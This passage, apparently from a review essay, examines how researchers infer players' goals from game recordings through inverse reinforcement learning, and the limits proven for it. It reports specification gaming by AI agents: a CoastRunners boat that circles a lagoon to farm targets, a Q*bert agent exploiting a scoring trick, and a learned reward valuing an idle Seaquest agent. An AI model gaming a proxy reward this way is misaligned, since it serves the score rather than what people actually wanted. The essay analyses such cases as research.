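The weights cannot be shares of motivation in any ordinary sense, because they depend on the units. If the researchers in the example had counted each unit of teamwork as two, the first choice would require w to be at least 0.67 and the second would require it to be at most 0.86. Advancement would seem to matter more, even though the player had made the same choices. Levelling speed, arena visits and days in a guild have no natural common unit, and Wang and colleagues do not say how they made the five scales comparable. With other equally reasonable units, advancement might not have come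 first.

The linear program also has a bias toward motives that make little difference to the player's choice. It requires only that the chosen move be at least as good as the alternatives. If a measure increased by the same amount wherever the player went, all moves would be equally good for a player who cared only about that measure, so the program could put all the weight on that motive and fit the data perfectly. Time in a guild and length of session are close to this, since a character who walks to another zone is still in the same guild. The networks must have given zones somewhat different values for these motives, or the program would not have spread the weights as it did. But part of the 0.21 for relationship and the 0.12 for escapism may come from this bias.

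The method also adds up five values that a player may be unable to obtain together. Suppose the road left leads to a camp where a player has time either to gain 10 units of advancement by playing alone or to gain 10 units of teamwork by helping a group. The road right leads to a dungeon that gives 6 units of each. A player who cares equally about the two motives should go right, because the dungeon is worth 6 and the camp only 5. But the method values the camp at 10 for advancement and 10 for teamwork, as if the player could get both. The weighted sum is therefore 10 for going left and 6 for going right whatever the weights are, so the method counts going right as a mistake.

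In general, adding separately optimized values never makes a move look worse than it is, but it can make some look much better. Wang and his co-authors know that this introduces a bias. Before predicting players' moves, they train a new network on the combined reward, which gives the correct value of the mixture. But they do not recalculate the weights, so the bias remains in the figures they report as players' motives.

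Comparisons between groups of players are somewhat safer, because a change of units would shift every group's weights in the same direction. Wang and colleagues found that priests, who heal other players, put more weight on relationships and warriors more on advancement. Guild members put more weight on relationships and teamwork than players without a guild. This last difference results partly from the measure, since the researchers measure relationship by time in a guild, which is zero for players without one.

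Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The weight on advancement rose sharply around November 2008, when the expansion *Wrath of the Lich King* raised the maximum level from 70 to 80 and players at level 70 rushed to gain the new levels. They may have wanted to advance all along but had no levels left to gain, in which case the expansion changed their opportunities rather than their motives.

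### Time played as a measure of escapism

The measure of escapism is the easiest to check, because Yee asked players about both escapism and their weekly hours. In the supplementary tables to *Motivations for Play in Online Games* (Yee, 2006), the correlation between the two is 0.11 for both men and women, so escapism accounts for only about 1% of the variation in hours. Hours correlated more strongly with advancement among men (0.20) and with relationships among women (0.15) than with escapism.

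This check is not conclusive, because weekly hours are not quite the same as session length and runs of daily logins. But a long session could mean that a group needed four hours to finish a dungeon, or that the player had a day off, so "time played" would be a more accurate label for the measure than "escapism".

The five measures also leave out discovery, although Yee's questions about it include one on exploring every zone in the world. A log of movements between zones seems well suited to measuring this motive, for example by counting first visits. Wang and his co-authors say they chose the motives they could often observe in the data. Without a measure of discovery, the method has to attribute a player's wandering into remote zones to one of the other five motives or treat it as a mistake.

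### Predicting the next move

The weights could help predict behaviour even if they don't reliably describe motives. Wang and his co-authors compared how often their method and several others correctly predicted where a player would go next.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Five motives with the inferred weights | 56.5% |
| Five motives with random noise added to the weights | 52.5% |
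| One value function fitted directly to players' choices | 47.2% |
| Advancement only | 45.9% |
| Imitating players' choices without inferring a reward | 31.0% |
| Method with a linear model in place of the neural network | 29.5% |

The most useful comparison is between the five motives, at 56.5%, and a player who only wants to advance, at 45.9%. Levelling up is the nearest thing to a visible score in *World of Warcraft*, so the gap of 10.6 percentage points is evidence that a model of players should include more than the score. The figure drops to 52.5% with noisy weights, which suggests that the particular weights also carry some information.

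The amount of information is hard to judge without a simpler comparison. Characters often stay in one zone for longer than ten minutes, and the paper gives no figure for a rule that always predicts that the player stays. If players stayed in 60% of cases, that rule would beat every method in the table. Wang and his co-authors also do not mention setting some players aside for the test, so the method may have had the advantage of being tested on moves it was trained on.

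Replacing the neural network with a linear model lowered accuracy by 27 points, far more than removing four of the five motives did. The imitation method did almost as badly as the linear model, but it used a support vector machine, which is simpler than the neural network. A neural network trained only to copy players might have done much better, so the table does not show that inferring a reward makes the predictions good.

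### Enjoying slow quests or not knowing better

Wang and his co-authors looked at the errors and found a problem they could not solve. Some players spend hundreds of hours on quests alone and gain levels slowly. They may enjoy the quests, or they may want to level up and not know a faster way. The researchers concede that their method has trouble telling the two apart. This is one case of a limit that computer scientists have proved for inverse reinforcement learning in general.

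The linear program can account for a slow quester by lowering the weight on advancement or by counting the slow moves as shortfalls, whichever makes the total smaller. A player who badly wants to level up but follows poor advice can therefore appear to care more about other things. None of the five measures rewards questing, so the method may well attribute a quest lover's long evenings of play to escapism.

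Wang and his co-authors planned to account for players' skill in later work. Luo and colleagues mention two systems that estimate skill from behaviour, QuickSkill, a 2022 system that uses a player's early games, and the older TrueSkill, which uses match results. Match results indicate skill when people are trying to win, but a person questing alone plays no matches. Levelling speed could be used to judge that person's skill only if the researcher already knew that the player wanted to level up.

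According to Luo and his co-authors, Green and others found in 2022 that measures of behaviour could predict which simulated playing styles a person resembled, but not which style the person claimed to have. The players may have misjudged themselves, or the simulated styles may have left out what mattered to them. In testing *Beyond Asking*, a 2026 system that builds profiles of players from what they do, researchers avoided this difficulty by checking whether it could recover traits they had given to simulated players. Their trial with real people had only 12 participants.

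Simulated players would allow a direct test of the problem Wang and his co-authors described. A researcher could program one player to value quests and another to value levels but hold a false belief about how to gain them. As with sacrifices in chess, a method could tell the two apart only if they behaved differently in some situation, such as after seeing another player level up much faster.

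## Reward-learning experiments that treat the score as the answer

A simulated player pursues the reward its programmer gives it, even if people playing the same game want something else. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with finishing. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

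The human players scored less than they could have, and lack of skill does not fully explain this. According to OpenAI, the agent's score was higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way, so even a perfect racer would have scored less. Ignorance is harder to rule out, because many players may never have noticed that the targets in the lagoon kept coming back. Showing them this would help settle the question, because someone who wanted points should stay and circle, while someone who wanted to race would probably try it for a minute and return to the course.

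OpenAI suggested letting agents learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to finish the race. Suppose a researcher does this, and that people average 100 points while the circling agent averages 120. The method correctly infers that people want to finish, and produces a boat that finishes quickly every time but hits fewer targets and scores 90 points. A researcher who measures success by score would rate this boat 10% worse than the people it learned from and 25% worse than the circling agent.

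### Demonstrators and judges who follow the score

Researchers who tried to learn rewards from Atari games in the late 2010s usually measured success by score. Whether this was a mistake depends on who the demonstrators were. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) hoped eventually to learn from people, but their demonstrators were programs they had trained to maximize the score. They used two games. In *Catcher*, the player moves a paddle, gaining a point for each falling block caught and losing one for each block missed. In *Enduro*, an Atari racing game, the player tries to pass other cars. The learning method received eight recordings of expert play.

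Their method, adversarial IRL, sets two neural networks against each other. One is a policy that tries to play like the demonstrator. The other assigns a reward f to each action and uses it to estimate the probability that the action came from the demonstrator and not from the policy:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

Here π is how often the policy takes that action in that situation. Suppose the demonstrator brakes at a certain bend 60% of the time and the policy only 20%. If the reward network has learned to set exp(f) to 0.6, then D is 0.6/0.8, or 75%, so the network classifies braking as probably the demonstrator's action. The policy gets more reward by braking more often. Once it also brakes 60% of the time, D is one half and the network can no longer distinguish its braking from the demonstrator's.

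In *Catcher*, the best versions of the method played about as well as the demonstrator. In *Enduro*, the simplest version scored nothing. The better ones learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, and they scored far fewer points than the demonstrator's 400 or more. The score was a fair test of whether the method had inferred the demonstrators' goal, because Tucker and colleagues had trained them only to maximize it. Some human players might enjoy crashing, so a researcher studying them could not assume that the score reflected their goals.

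Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, did use a human demonstrator, an expert game tester who recorded between three and nine episodes of each of nine games. They combined these recordings with comparisons. A judge watches two clips of the agent's play, each 1.7 seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward network then learns to predict the judge's choices:

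P(judge prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the network assigns to the two clips. This is Boltzmann rationality with clips in place of actions and β set to 1. The agent starts by imitating the tester and then trains to collect the predicted reward, while the judge keeps comparing new clips.

The tester was probably trying to score points. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the tester's scores averaged 33,220 and never fell below 32,300, which is hard to do by accident. The same person averaged −8 in *Pong*, a losing score, but that is more likely due to a lack of skill than a wish to lose.

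In most of the experiments, the judge was a program that chose whichever clip earned more points, making as many as 6,800 comparisons per game. With this judge, the agents beat pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games and reached superhuman scores in *Pong* and *Enduro*.

Ibarz and colleagues also hired people as judges. Agents taught by these judges scored about as well in most games and better in *Beamrider*, a space shooter, but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Part of the reason was that the judges made mistakes in 5% to 10% of the comparisons. They also cared about things other than the score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the judge marked down clips in which the explorer died, although dying loses no points, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes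 let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

Ibarz and colleagues list this difference as a source of error, and they call the game's reward the "true" one. That makes sense for a test of whether an agent can learn *Breakout* without seeing the score. But it is backwards as an account of what the judges wanted, because a person who thinks dying is bad has not made a mistake. The agents did not succeed by the judges' standards either. Presumably nobody wanted an explorer who hardly moves, so some of the fault lies with the method rather than with the choice to measure success by the game's score.

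### Ranking play by score

An agent that only imitates will rarely play much better than its demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tried to overcome this limit by ranking recordings from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, learns a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-ranked recordings, using the same formula that Ibarz and colleagues used for clips. An agent trained on that reward may outperform all of the recordings. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so the network could not use it.

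T-REX would work the same way if demonstrators ranked their own attempts by style or daring instead of score. But in the main Atari experiments, the demonstrators were again programs learning to maximize the score. Brown and colleagues recorded one full game at each of 12 stages of training and ranked the recordings by score. In a separate test, they also used score to rank play by human beginners, taking 12 recordings per game from a public collection.

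| Game | Demonstrators | Best demonstration | Agent trained with T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | Partly trained programs | 32 | 221 |
| *Q\*bert* | Partly trained programs | 800 | 32,346 |
| *Hero* | Partly trained programs | 13,235 | 0 |
| *Q\*bert* | Human beginners | 875 | 6,869 |
| *Space Invaders* | Human beginners | 470 | 1,092 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | Human beginners | 1,360 | 551 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Human beginners | 2,600 | 0 |

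T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games when it learned from programs' play, and in three of five when it learned from beginners' play. The second result shows that T-REX can learn what separates high-scoring from low-scoring human play, but not that the beginners wanted a high score, though in *Space Invaders* most of them probably did. Brown and colleagues also removed some evidence about other aims by treating recordings with the same score as duplicates and keeping only one. If one beginner reached 400 points by shooting steadily and another by hiding for most of the game and then attacking, only one of those recordings would stay in the data.

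The T-REX agent scored 32,346 in *Q\*bert*, where the player is supposed to hop around a pyramid and change the colour of its cubes while avoiding enemies such as Coily, a snake. The agent found a repeatable way to score by luring Coily over the edge, which none of the demonstrations showed. This resembles circling in the lagoon, but by the measure that Brown and colleagues used, it was one of the method's greatest successes. Players may mind it less than a boat that never finishes, because tricking Coily is a normal part of *Q\*bert*, but the score does not measure this.

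Brown and colleagues also asked paid online workers to compare videos of the programs' games after reading a short description of each game's goal. The workers' majority choices agreed with the score between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. Brown and colleagues treat the disagreements as noise. Many of them probably were, since some workers may have clicked at random. But if a worker preferred a daring game to a dull one with more points, that choice would also have counted as noise. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

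### Playing Enduro to keep level

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to T-REX, included human play that was deliberately not aimed at scoring. One of the researchers played *Enduro* in four different ways. The new method had already learned a range of plausible reward functions from recordings of the programs' play, ranked by score, and it used those functions to estimate how good each of the four drives was.

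| How the researcher drove | Game score | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to play well | 177 | 246.7 |
| Alternately passed cars and let them pass | 44 | 230.0 |
| Stayed right beside the last car | 0 | 190.8 |
| Drove fast and rammed other cars | 0 | 148.4 |

The estimates fall in a sensible order and even separate two drives that both scored 0, which is a good result for someone who wants a car that wins races. But the driver who stayed beside the last car did exactly what they had set out to do. The estimate of 190.8 for that drive measures how well it would suit someone who wants to pass cars, which this driver did not want to do at the time.

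Three years earlier, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had deliberately trained an *Enduro* agent to drive in much the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* developed the method of comparing clips that Ibarz and colleagues later built on. For ordinary *Enduro*, the researchers told judges to favour clips in which the agent passed "as many cars as you can" and was not overtaken. They also wrote instructions for an "even mode", in which the agent should neither pass other cars nor let them pass, and judged those clips themselves. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, the agent stayed almost exactly level with other cars for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background confused it.

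Keeping level was a success for this agent and a poor performance for the driver in the later study, because the two groups had different goals in mind for the same game. The even-mode agent also shows that researchers can use clip comparisons without treating the score as the goal. They adopt the score as the goal when they replace the human judge with a program that reads it.

Christiano and colleagues had no numerical measure of success in even mode, so they watched the agent and published videos of it. They could have counted how often it passed a car or fell behind, but only because they already knew what they wanted it to do. A researcher studying a recording of a stranger's play would first have to work out what the stranger was trying to do.

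A known score can also expose serious errors. In the 2020 study, Brown and colleagues found that their method gave an estimated value of about 2,472 to an agent that did nothing in *Seaquest* and about 56 to a trained agent. The idle agent survived for almost 100,000 steps, and the method had apparently learned that surviving was good. The researchers could see that this was wrong because the idle agent scored 0. When they added one recording of an idle agent and ranked it last, the idle agent's estimated value dropped to −322. Without the score, they would have needed other evidence that players do not want to sit still.

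### Models that copy recorded play

Many recent game-playing models are trained without a reward function, at least at first. In *behaviour cloning*, a model learns to predict which buttons people press on a given screen. *Pixels to Play* (2025) points out that training on the score requires researchers to extract it from each game, which usually limits them to one game at a time. It adds that the resulting play often looks very unlike a person's. This fits the finding that a score-trained *Seaquest* agent resembled human players less than an agent that pressed buttons at random did.

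Copying also works on a much larger scale. *NitroGen* (2026) presents a model trained on 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games. The videos show the player's controller on screen, so software can read which buttons the player pressed. According to *Cortex* (2026), another public collection has more than 8,300 hours of play with the players' inputs recorded directly.

Because these models do not need a score, they can learn from players who ignore it. If someone avoids every coin in *Super Mario Bros.*, a model that copies them will learn to avoid coins too, but only if the recording is in its training data. People who display their controllers in public videos are probably more skilled than most players and more concerned with entertaining viewers. A child making up their own game is unlikely to post such a video.

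Researchers then discard part of what they collect. *Cortex* reports that NitroGen filtered its videos by how much the player was doing. *ActSWM* (2026) describes removing every frame without input and, where a game records deaths, the frames just after each death. This is a reasonable way to remove menus, pauses and stretches when the player has left the room, but it would also remove much of NotEntirelySure's waiting beside the flagpoles, which was essential to the aim of scoring low.

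Recordings that survive the filtering go into one pool, which can mix up players' different aims. Suppose a game has three forks, and 60% of the players are racers who always turn right, while 40% are explorers who always turn left. A model that sees only the current screen will copy the overall proportions and turn right 60% of the time at each fork. It will take the racers' route 22% of the time (0.6³) and the explorers' route 6% of the time (0.4³). The remaining 72% of the time, it will mix left and right turns, which none of the players did.

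A model with a longer memory could avoid this by learning that a player who has turned left twice will probably do so again. Luo and colleagues describe NitroGen as working from a short stretch of recent play and without written instructions, so it would have little evidence of the player's habit if the forks were minutes apart. This matters less for building a capable player than for understanding the recorded ones. NitroGen's makers judge it by how often it completes tasks, and in games it had not seen before, it did up to 52% better than models trained from scratch.

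### Adding goals to recordings afterwards

Labelling each recording with a goal could help distinguish racers from explorers. Asking thousands of strangers what they were trying to do is impractical, so researchers often use software to add the goals afterwards. *Player-1* (2026) describes a collection of 6,044 recordings from 172 games, totalling about 16 hours. A model that can interpret images used the play to write a goal for each task and the reasoning behind each turn. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) does something similar for recordings from 21 big-budget games, adding instructions that cover short, medium and long stretches of play.

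These labels are useful for teaching a model to follow instructions. They are weaker evidence of what the players wanted, because the software has to infer the goal from the same behaviour that the goal is supposed to explain. An annotator labelling the 500-point run of *Super Mario Bros.* might write "reach the flagpole", which would be correct but would omit the player's goal of keeping the score low. It might also invent a sensible reason for avoiding a coin, such as saving time, and a model trained on the label would learn that invented reason.

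Some labels rest on an even simpler rule, which assumes that the player was trying to do whatever they ended up doing. *Attacca* (2026) describes software that applies this rule to *Minecraft*. When the software detects that the player has interacted with something, it marks the object that was at the centre of the screen just before, and traces it back through the earlier frames as the player's target. *Attacca* reports that the software sometimes marks the tool in the player's hand and labels it as coal or diamond ore. Better image recognition could fix that error, but if a player exploring a cave came across some coal and took it, the software would still label the coal as their target for the whole walk.

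Researchers don't have to infer a player's goal when they assign the task themselves. In *Game2Player* (2026), AI players attempted 3,436 tasks in 568 adapted web games, so the goal of each attempt is known. According to Luo and colleagues, training on the resulting 307 hours of play raised one model's progress on a separate benchmark from 30% to 53%. Assigned tasks would be a less reliable guide to human players' goals, because a person given a task may still do something else.

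Developers can also reintroduce a designer's goal at the end of training. Luo and colleagues describe Gamer, a 2026 model that first learned from about 2,400 hours of recorded play and then from about 1,000 hours of annotated play in *Honkai: Star Rail*, a role-playing game. In a final stage, its makers rewarded it for progress that the game could confirm. Between the first stage and the last, the share of milestones it reached rose from 34% to 80% on one side quest and from 48% to 84% on another, neither of which it had trained on. If some of the recorded players had liked to wander off and look at the scenery, the first stage could have taught the model to do the same, and the last would have discouraged it.

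## What goes wrong when the score is assumed to be the goal

Players who do not maximize the visible score may pursue another objective, accept an added constraint, look for a harder game, value the process of playing, or have several aims at once. The table sorts the main cases by which of these applies and by how well the evidence rules out other explanations, such as lack of skill, a false belief, or exploring now to score later.

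| How the aim departs from the score | Case | How well the evidence excludes other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Another objective | 500-point run of *Super Mario Bros.* | Very well: the player knew the scoring rules, and the score fell over the years |
| Another objective | Speedruns of *Super Mario 64* | Very well: runners publish their rules and times |
| Another objective | Completionists and achievement hunters | Well for those who gave interviews, poorly from badges alone |
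| Added constraint | Ironman accounts in *Old School RuneScape* | Very well now that the account type shows the rule, poorly before 2014 |
| Harder game | Children choosing settings for a tossing game | Fairly well: they chose easier settings for stickers, but curiosity about their own ability still fits |
| Valued process | Children who kept trying worse machines | Fairly well: most could name the best machine, but they may have been learning for later |
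| Valued process | Players of *Little Alchemy 2* | Partly: the game has no score, but a wish to collect elements fits as well as a wish for more options |
| Valued process | Attacking style in chess | Poorly: a habit or a mistaken belief fits equally well |
| Several aims at once | People judging clips of Atari play | Fairly well: researchers found out what the judges cared about besides points, though the judges also made mistakes |
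| Several aims at once | Players who hold fire in *ARC Raiders* | Poorly: fear of losing loot and expected reciprocity both fit |
| Several aims at once | *World of Warcraft* players | Poorly: slow players may not know a faster way to level up |

The evidence is strongest where players wrote down their aim or an adult gave them one, and weakest where researchers had little besides a record of moves. Objectives and constraints aren't necessarily more common than a love of the process, but they are easier to document, because speedrunners have to follow published rules to get onto a leaderboard, while players who like sacrificing pieces don't have to say so.

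### A player who seldom uses the weapon

Suppose a player keeps meeting guards. Using a weapon on a guard earns 10 points, and sneaking past earns 6. The player sneaks past 9 times in 10.

Under Boltzmann rationality, the natural logarithm of the odds of using the weapon equals β times the difference in value. The odds are 1 to 9, and the logarithm of 1/9 is −2.20. If only points count, then

β × (10 − 6) = −2.20

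and β is −0.55. A negative β describes someone who prefers the worse option, and prefers it more strongly the worse it is. A researcher who bars negative values gets β = 0 as the best fit, so the player looks either perverse or random.

Now suppose that the player wants points but dislikes using the weapon, as if each use cost c points. The difference in value becomes 10 − c − 6, or 4 − c, and the observed choices fit whenever

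β × (c − 4) = 2.20

c is 6.2 if β is 1 and 8.4 if β is 0.5. The player might also have a strict rule against the weapon and break it by accident one time in ten, perhaps by pressing the wrong button.

These readings make different predictions if the game's designers raise the reward for using the weapon from 10 points to 20.

| Reading | Chance of using the weapon at 10 points | Chance at 20 points |
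|---|---|---|
| Only points count, β = −0.55 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Only points count, β = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Points count but the weapon has a cost, β = 1 and c = 6.2 | 0.1 | 0.9996 |
| Strict rule, with slips one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A careful researcher could reject only the random reading without changing the game. If the player uses the weapon on 10 of 100 guards, the random reading makes that record about 10¹⁶ times less probable than the other readings do. A researcher who reports the best β without checking how well it fits will miss this. Checking the fit would not rule out the perverse reading, because it fits the record perfectly.

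Even with the new payoff, the prediction for a player who dislikes the weapon depends on β. With β = 0.5 and c = 8.4, the chance of using it at 20 points is 0.94. With β = 0.1 and c = 26, it is 0.23. As β gets smaller and c larger, the prediction approaches 0.1, so a very strong dislike combined with careless play can still be mistaken for a strict rule.

One of the main reasons to infer a reward function is to predict behaviour in a changed game. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a reward function inferred from expert drivers, which self-driving cars can use in places where nobody recorded any driving. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take after such a change when the observer does not know the agent's beliefs about the world.

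A wrong reading also matters to anyone building a program to play for this player. A program that assumes only points count will use the weapon on every guard, whatever β the researcher found, because β describes the player's mistakes, which the program is supposed to avoid. If using the weapon is as bad to the player as losing 6.2 points, each use is worth 3.8 points to them and sneaking past is worth 6, so the program leaves them 2.2 points worse off at every guard. If the player has a strict rule against using the weapon, the program ruins the run at the first guard.

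### Any behaviour fits any goal

Some explanations of a player's behavior make the same predictions as each other, however much the game's designers change the payoffs. A player who wants points but is dependably bad at getting them (β = −0.55) behaves exactly like one who wants to lose points and is fairly good at it (β = 0.55), because the formula multiplies β by value and the two minus signs cancel.

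Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person with two parts, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is whatever turns wants into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's policy, then

p(R) = π

An observer sees the player's policy π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. By the theorem, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward function. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

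More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this ambiguity with two more familiar kinds. Doubling every reward changes neither the best behaviour nor the order of the person's preferences, so that ambiguity is harmless. A driver who always takes the ring road might like speed or dislike traffic lights. If the driver is ideally rational, an observer could find out which by watching them in enough different cities, but this need not work if the driver's irrationality could take any form.

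The slow questers in *World of Warcraft* are an example of this limit. They might love quests and plan well, or they might want levels and plan badly. These are different pairs of planner p and reward R, but both give the same policy π.

Acting on the wrong pair can cause large losses. Suppose a program has to decide once whether to use the weapon on someone's behalf, and each option could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to that person. The wrong choice could leave them 2 worse off than the right one. Tossing a coin cuts the worst expected loss to 1, and no other approach does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a program follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

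### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not necessarily rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and describe three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be.

If a player always sneaks past the guards, three absurd explanations fit the behavior. The player may want nothing and just happen to act this way. The player may want, at every moment, only to do exactly what they are doing. Or the player may want to do anything else, and always do what they want least.

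The absurd explanations are short because they contain little beyond the behaviour itself. Any explanation that fits the behaviour must be able to produce it, so a few extra lines of code can turn that explanation into an absurd one. A sensible explanation also has to describe the player's biases. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced how much people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes the sensible explanation longer, though they present this as a conjecture.

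The conjecture is open to doubt. If people's brains contain something like wants and plans, a sensible explanation can be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, even if it is very long. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because the shortest way to write them would be to add to the sensible one. The argument also seems to count against physics. Someone could "explain" the universe with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, but few people take this as a reason to stop preferring simple laws.

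This reply is fairly convincing against the three absurd explanations, but much weaker against reversing the signs. If a sensible planner and reward function fit the behaviour, so do their negatives, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length. If they add five bits, and each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the reversed explanation starts out 32 times less probable than the sensible one. More evidence will never change that ratio, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. Another programming language might also make the reversed one shorter. Someone who only wants to predict the play can ignore the choice between them, but it matters to someone trying to help the player, because helping means getting them points under one explanation and losing them points under the other.

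Another reply is that people judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions not learned from behaviour alone. One such assumption might be that people rarely do what they want least. It would rule out the perverse reading of the weapon player, but a researcher has to assume it before reading the log, because nothing in the log supports it.

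Economists have long made a stronger assumption, that people choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann say this is often acceptable but warn that failing to reach a goal does not show that someone wanted to fail. Dan Hsu, for example, spent eight hours failing to unlock an achievement in *Call of Duty 4*. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) explains that, in practice, a method for inferring goals must either assume a behavioural model or learn one from data.

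### Which errors are harmless

Any assumed model of human behaviour will be partly wrong, so a researcher needs to know how much the errors matter. The researcher might stop treating the score as the goal, assume Boltzmann rationality, and let the method infer the reward.

The maximum-entropy model, a close relative of Boltzmann rationality, can fit a player's actions perfectly even when the player chooses in a completely different way. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), any policy that gives every action some probability fits this model under some reward function. If a researcher fixes the reward, every error ends up in the estimate of β, or in the inferred reward if the model is fixed instead.

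Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors a method can tolerate under two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to lead to the same best behaviour as the player's real reward. The stronger one requires the two rewards to give the same ranking of all possible policies.

The assumption of Boltzmann rationality is fairly safe by the weaker standard. It works whenever the player takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, whatever pattern the mistakes otherwise follow. By the stronger standard, it works only if the player is Boltzmann-rational, although the researcher can use any positive value of β, even one that doesn't match the player's.

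Suppose the player can also talk to a guard, and they like sneaking best, talking second and using the weapon least. They sneak past 80% of the time, but the weapon button is next to the sneak button, so they use the weapon 15% of the time and talk only 5%. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly infer that the player likes sneaking best, but it will wrongly infer that they prefer using the weapon to talking, because in that model people make their worst mistakes least often. The error is harmless while sneaking is possible, but if a new level has no way to sneak past, a program with this reward will choose the weapon.

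Assuming that players always choose the best action is much riskier. Skalse and Abate prove that this model tolerates no errors by either standard. Even if the assumption is true, the players' behaviour does not reveal how they rank the worse policies.

The condition that the best action must also be the most common fails for players who consistently misjudge the game. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person in a grid maze, with one reward near the bottom and another further away at the top. Someone who looks only four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and goes there. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that the bottom reward must be nearly as good as the top one, or better. In simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did when the method accounted for it. A short-sighted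 game player who takes a nearby coin and misses a distant treasure would mislead an observer in the same way.

### How far small errors can mislead

In the 2023 results, an inferred reward is either right or wrong, so they do not show whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

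They found that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to differences close to 1. Suppose β is 1. A player who values using the weapon 0.01 more than sneaking will use it 50.25% of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less will use it 49.75% of the time. Their preferences are exact opposites, but an observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell them apart.

This is not very worrying by itself, because both players are almost indifferent. But Skalse and Abate show that the problem remains even if researchers consider only reward functions above a certain size. A large reward function can still barely affect choices, for instance if it gives 100 points at every step whatever the player does.

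Errors in γ, the number that makes later rewards count for less, can be just as serious. Suppose a player can go straight to an exit or pass through a side room first, and always goes straight. The researcher assumes that γ is 0.99, but the player's real γ is 0.98. One reward function that fits the behaviour gives 989 for entering the room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it a step later. With γ at 0.99, the penalty counts as 990, so the detour is worth −1 and the player is right to avoid it. With γ at 0.98, the penalty counts as 980, so the detour is worth 9, and a program that uses this reward function with the player's real γ will take it every time.

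A smaller error in γ can cause the same problem if the rewards are larger. Suppose the player's real γ is 0.9899, only 0.0001 below the researcher's. A reward function that gives 98,999 for entering the room and takes away 100,000 for leaving it makes the detour worth −1 with the researcher's γ and 9 with the player's. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in γ, however small, the usual models cannot guarantee a difference below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the real one, so the two could be unrelated.

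Errors about how the game works can also make a player's goal hard to infer. Suppose a floor is icy, so that a player who presses right slides right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these movements. Another takes away 1 point for sliding straight right and gives 2 for each diagonal, so pressing right still earns 1 point on average. If both functions give the opposite points for the matching leftward movements, pressing right is better than pressing left under either one. On a dry floor, where pressing right always moves the player straight right, pressing right is better under the first function and pressing left is better under the second. A researcher who thinks the icy floor is dry therefore cannot tell which way the player would want to go on a dry floor. The same problem arises when the player wrongly believes that a dry floor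 is icy.

These results describe the worst case. One pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if the method would work well for most players. The pair can be unrealistic, since hardly anyone values entering a room at 989 points and leaving it at −1,000. Skalse and Abate note that researchers might avoid some of these problems by ruling out unlikely reward functions in advance, provided they don't rule out the player's real one. For example, an error in γ may do no harm if the player is known to care about only one event in the game.

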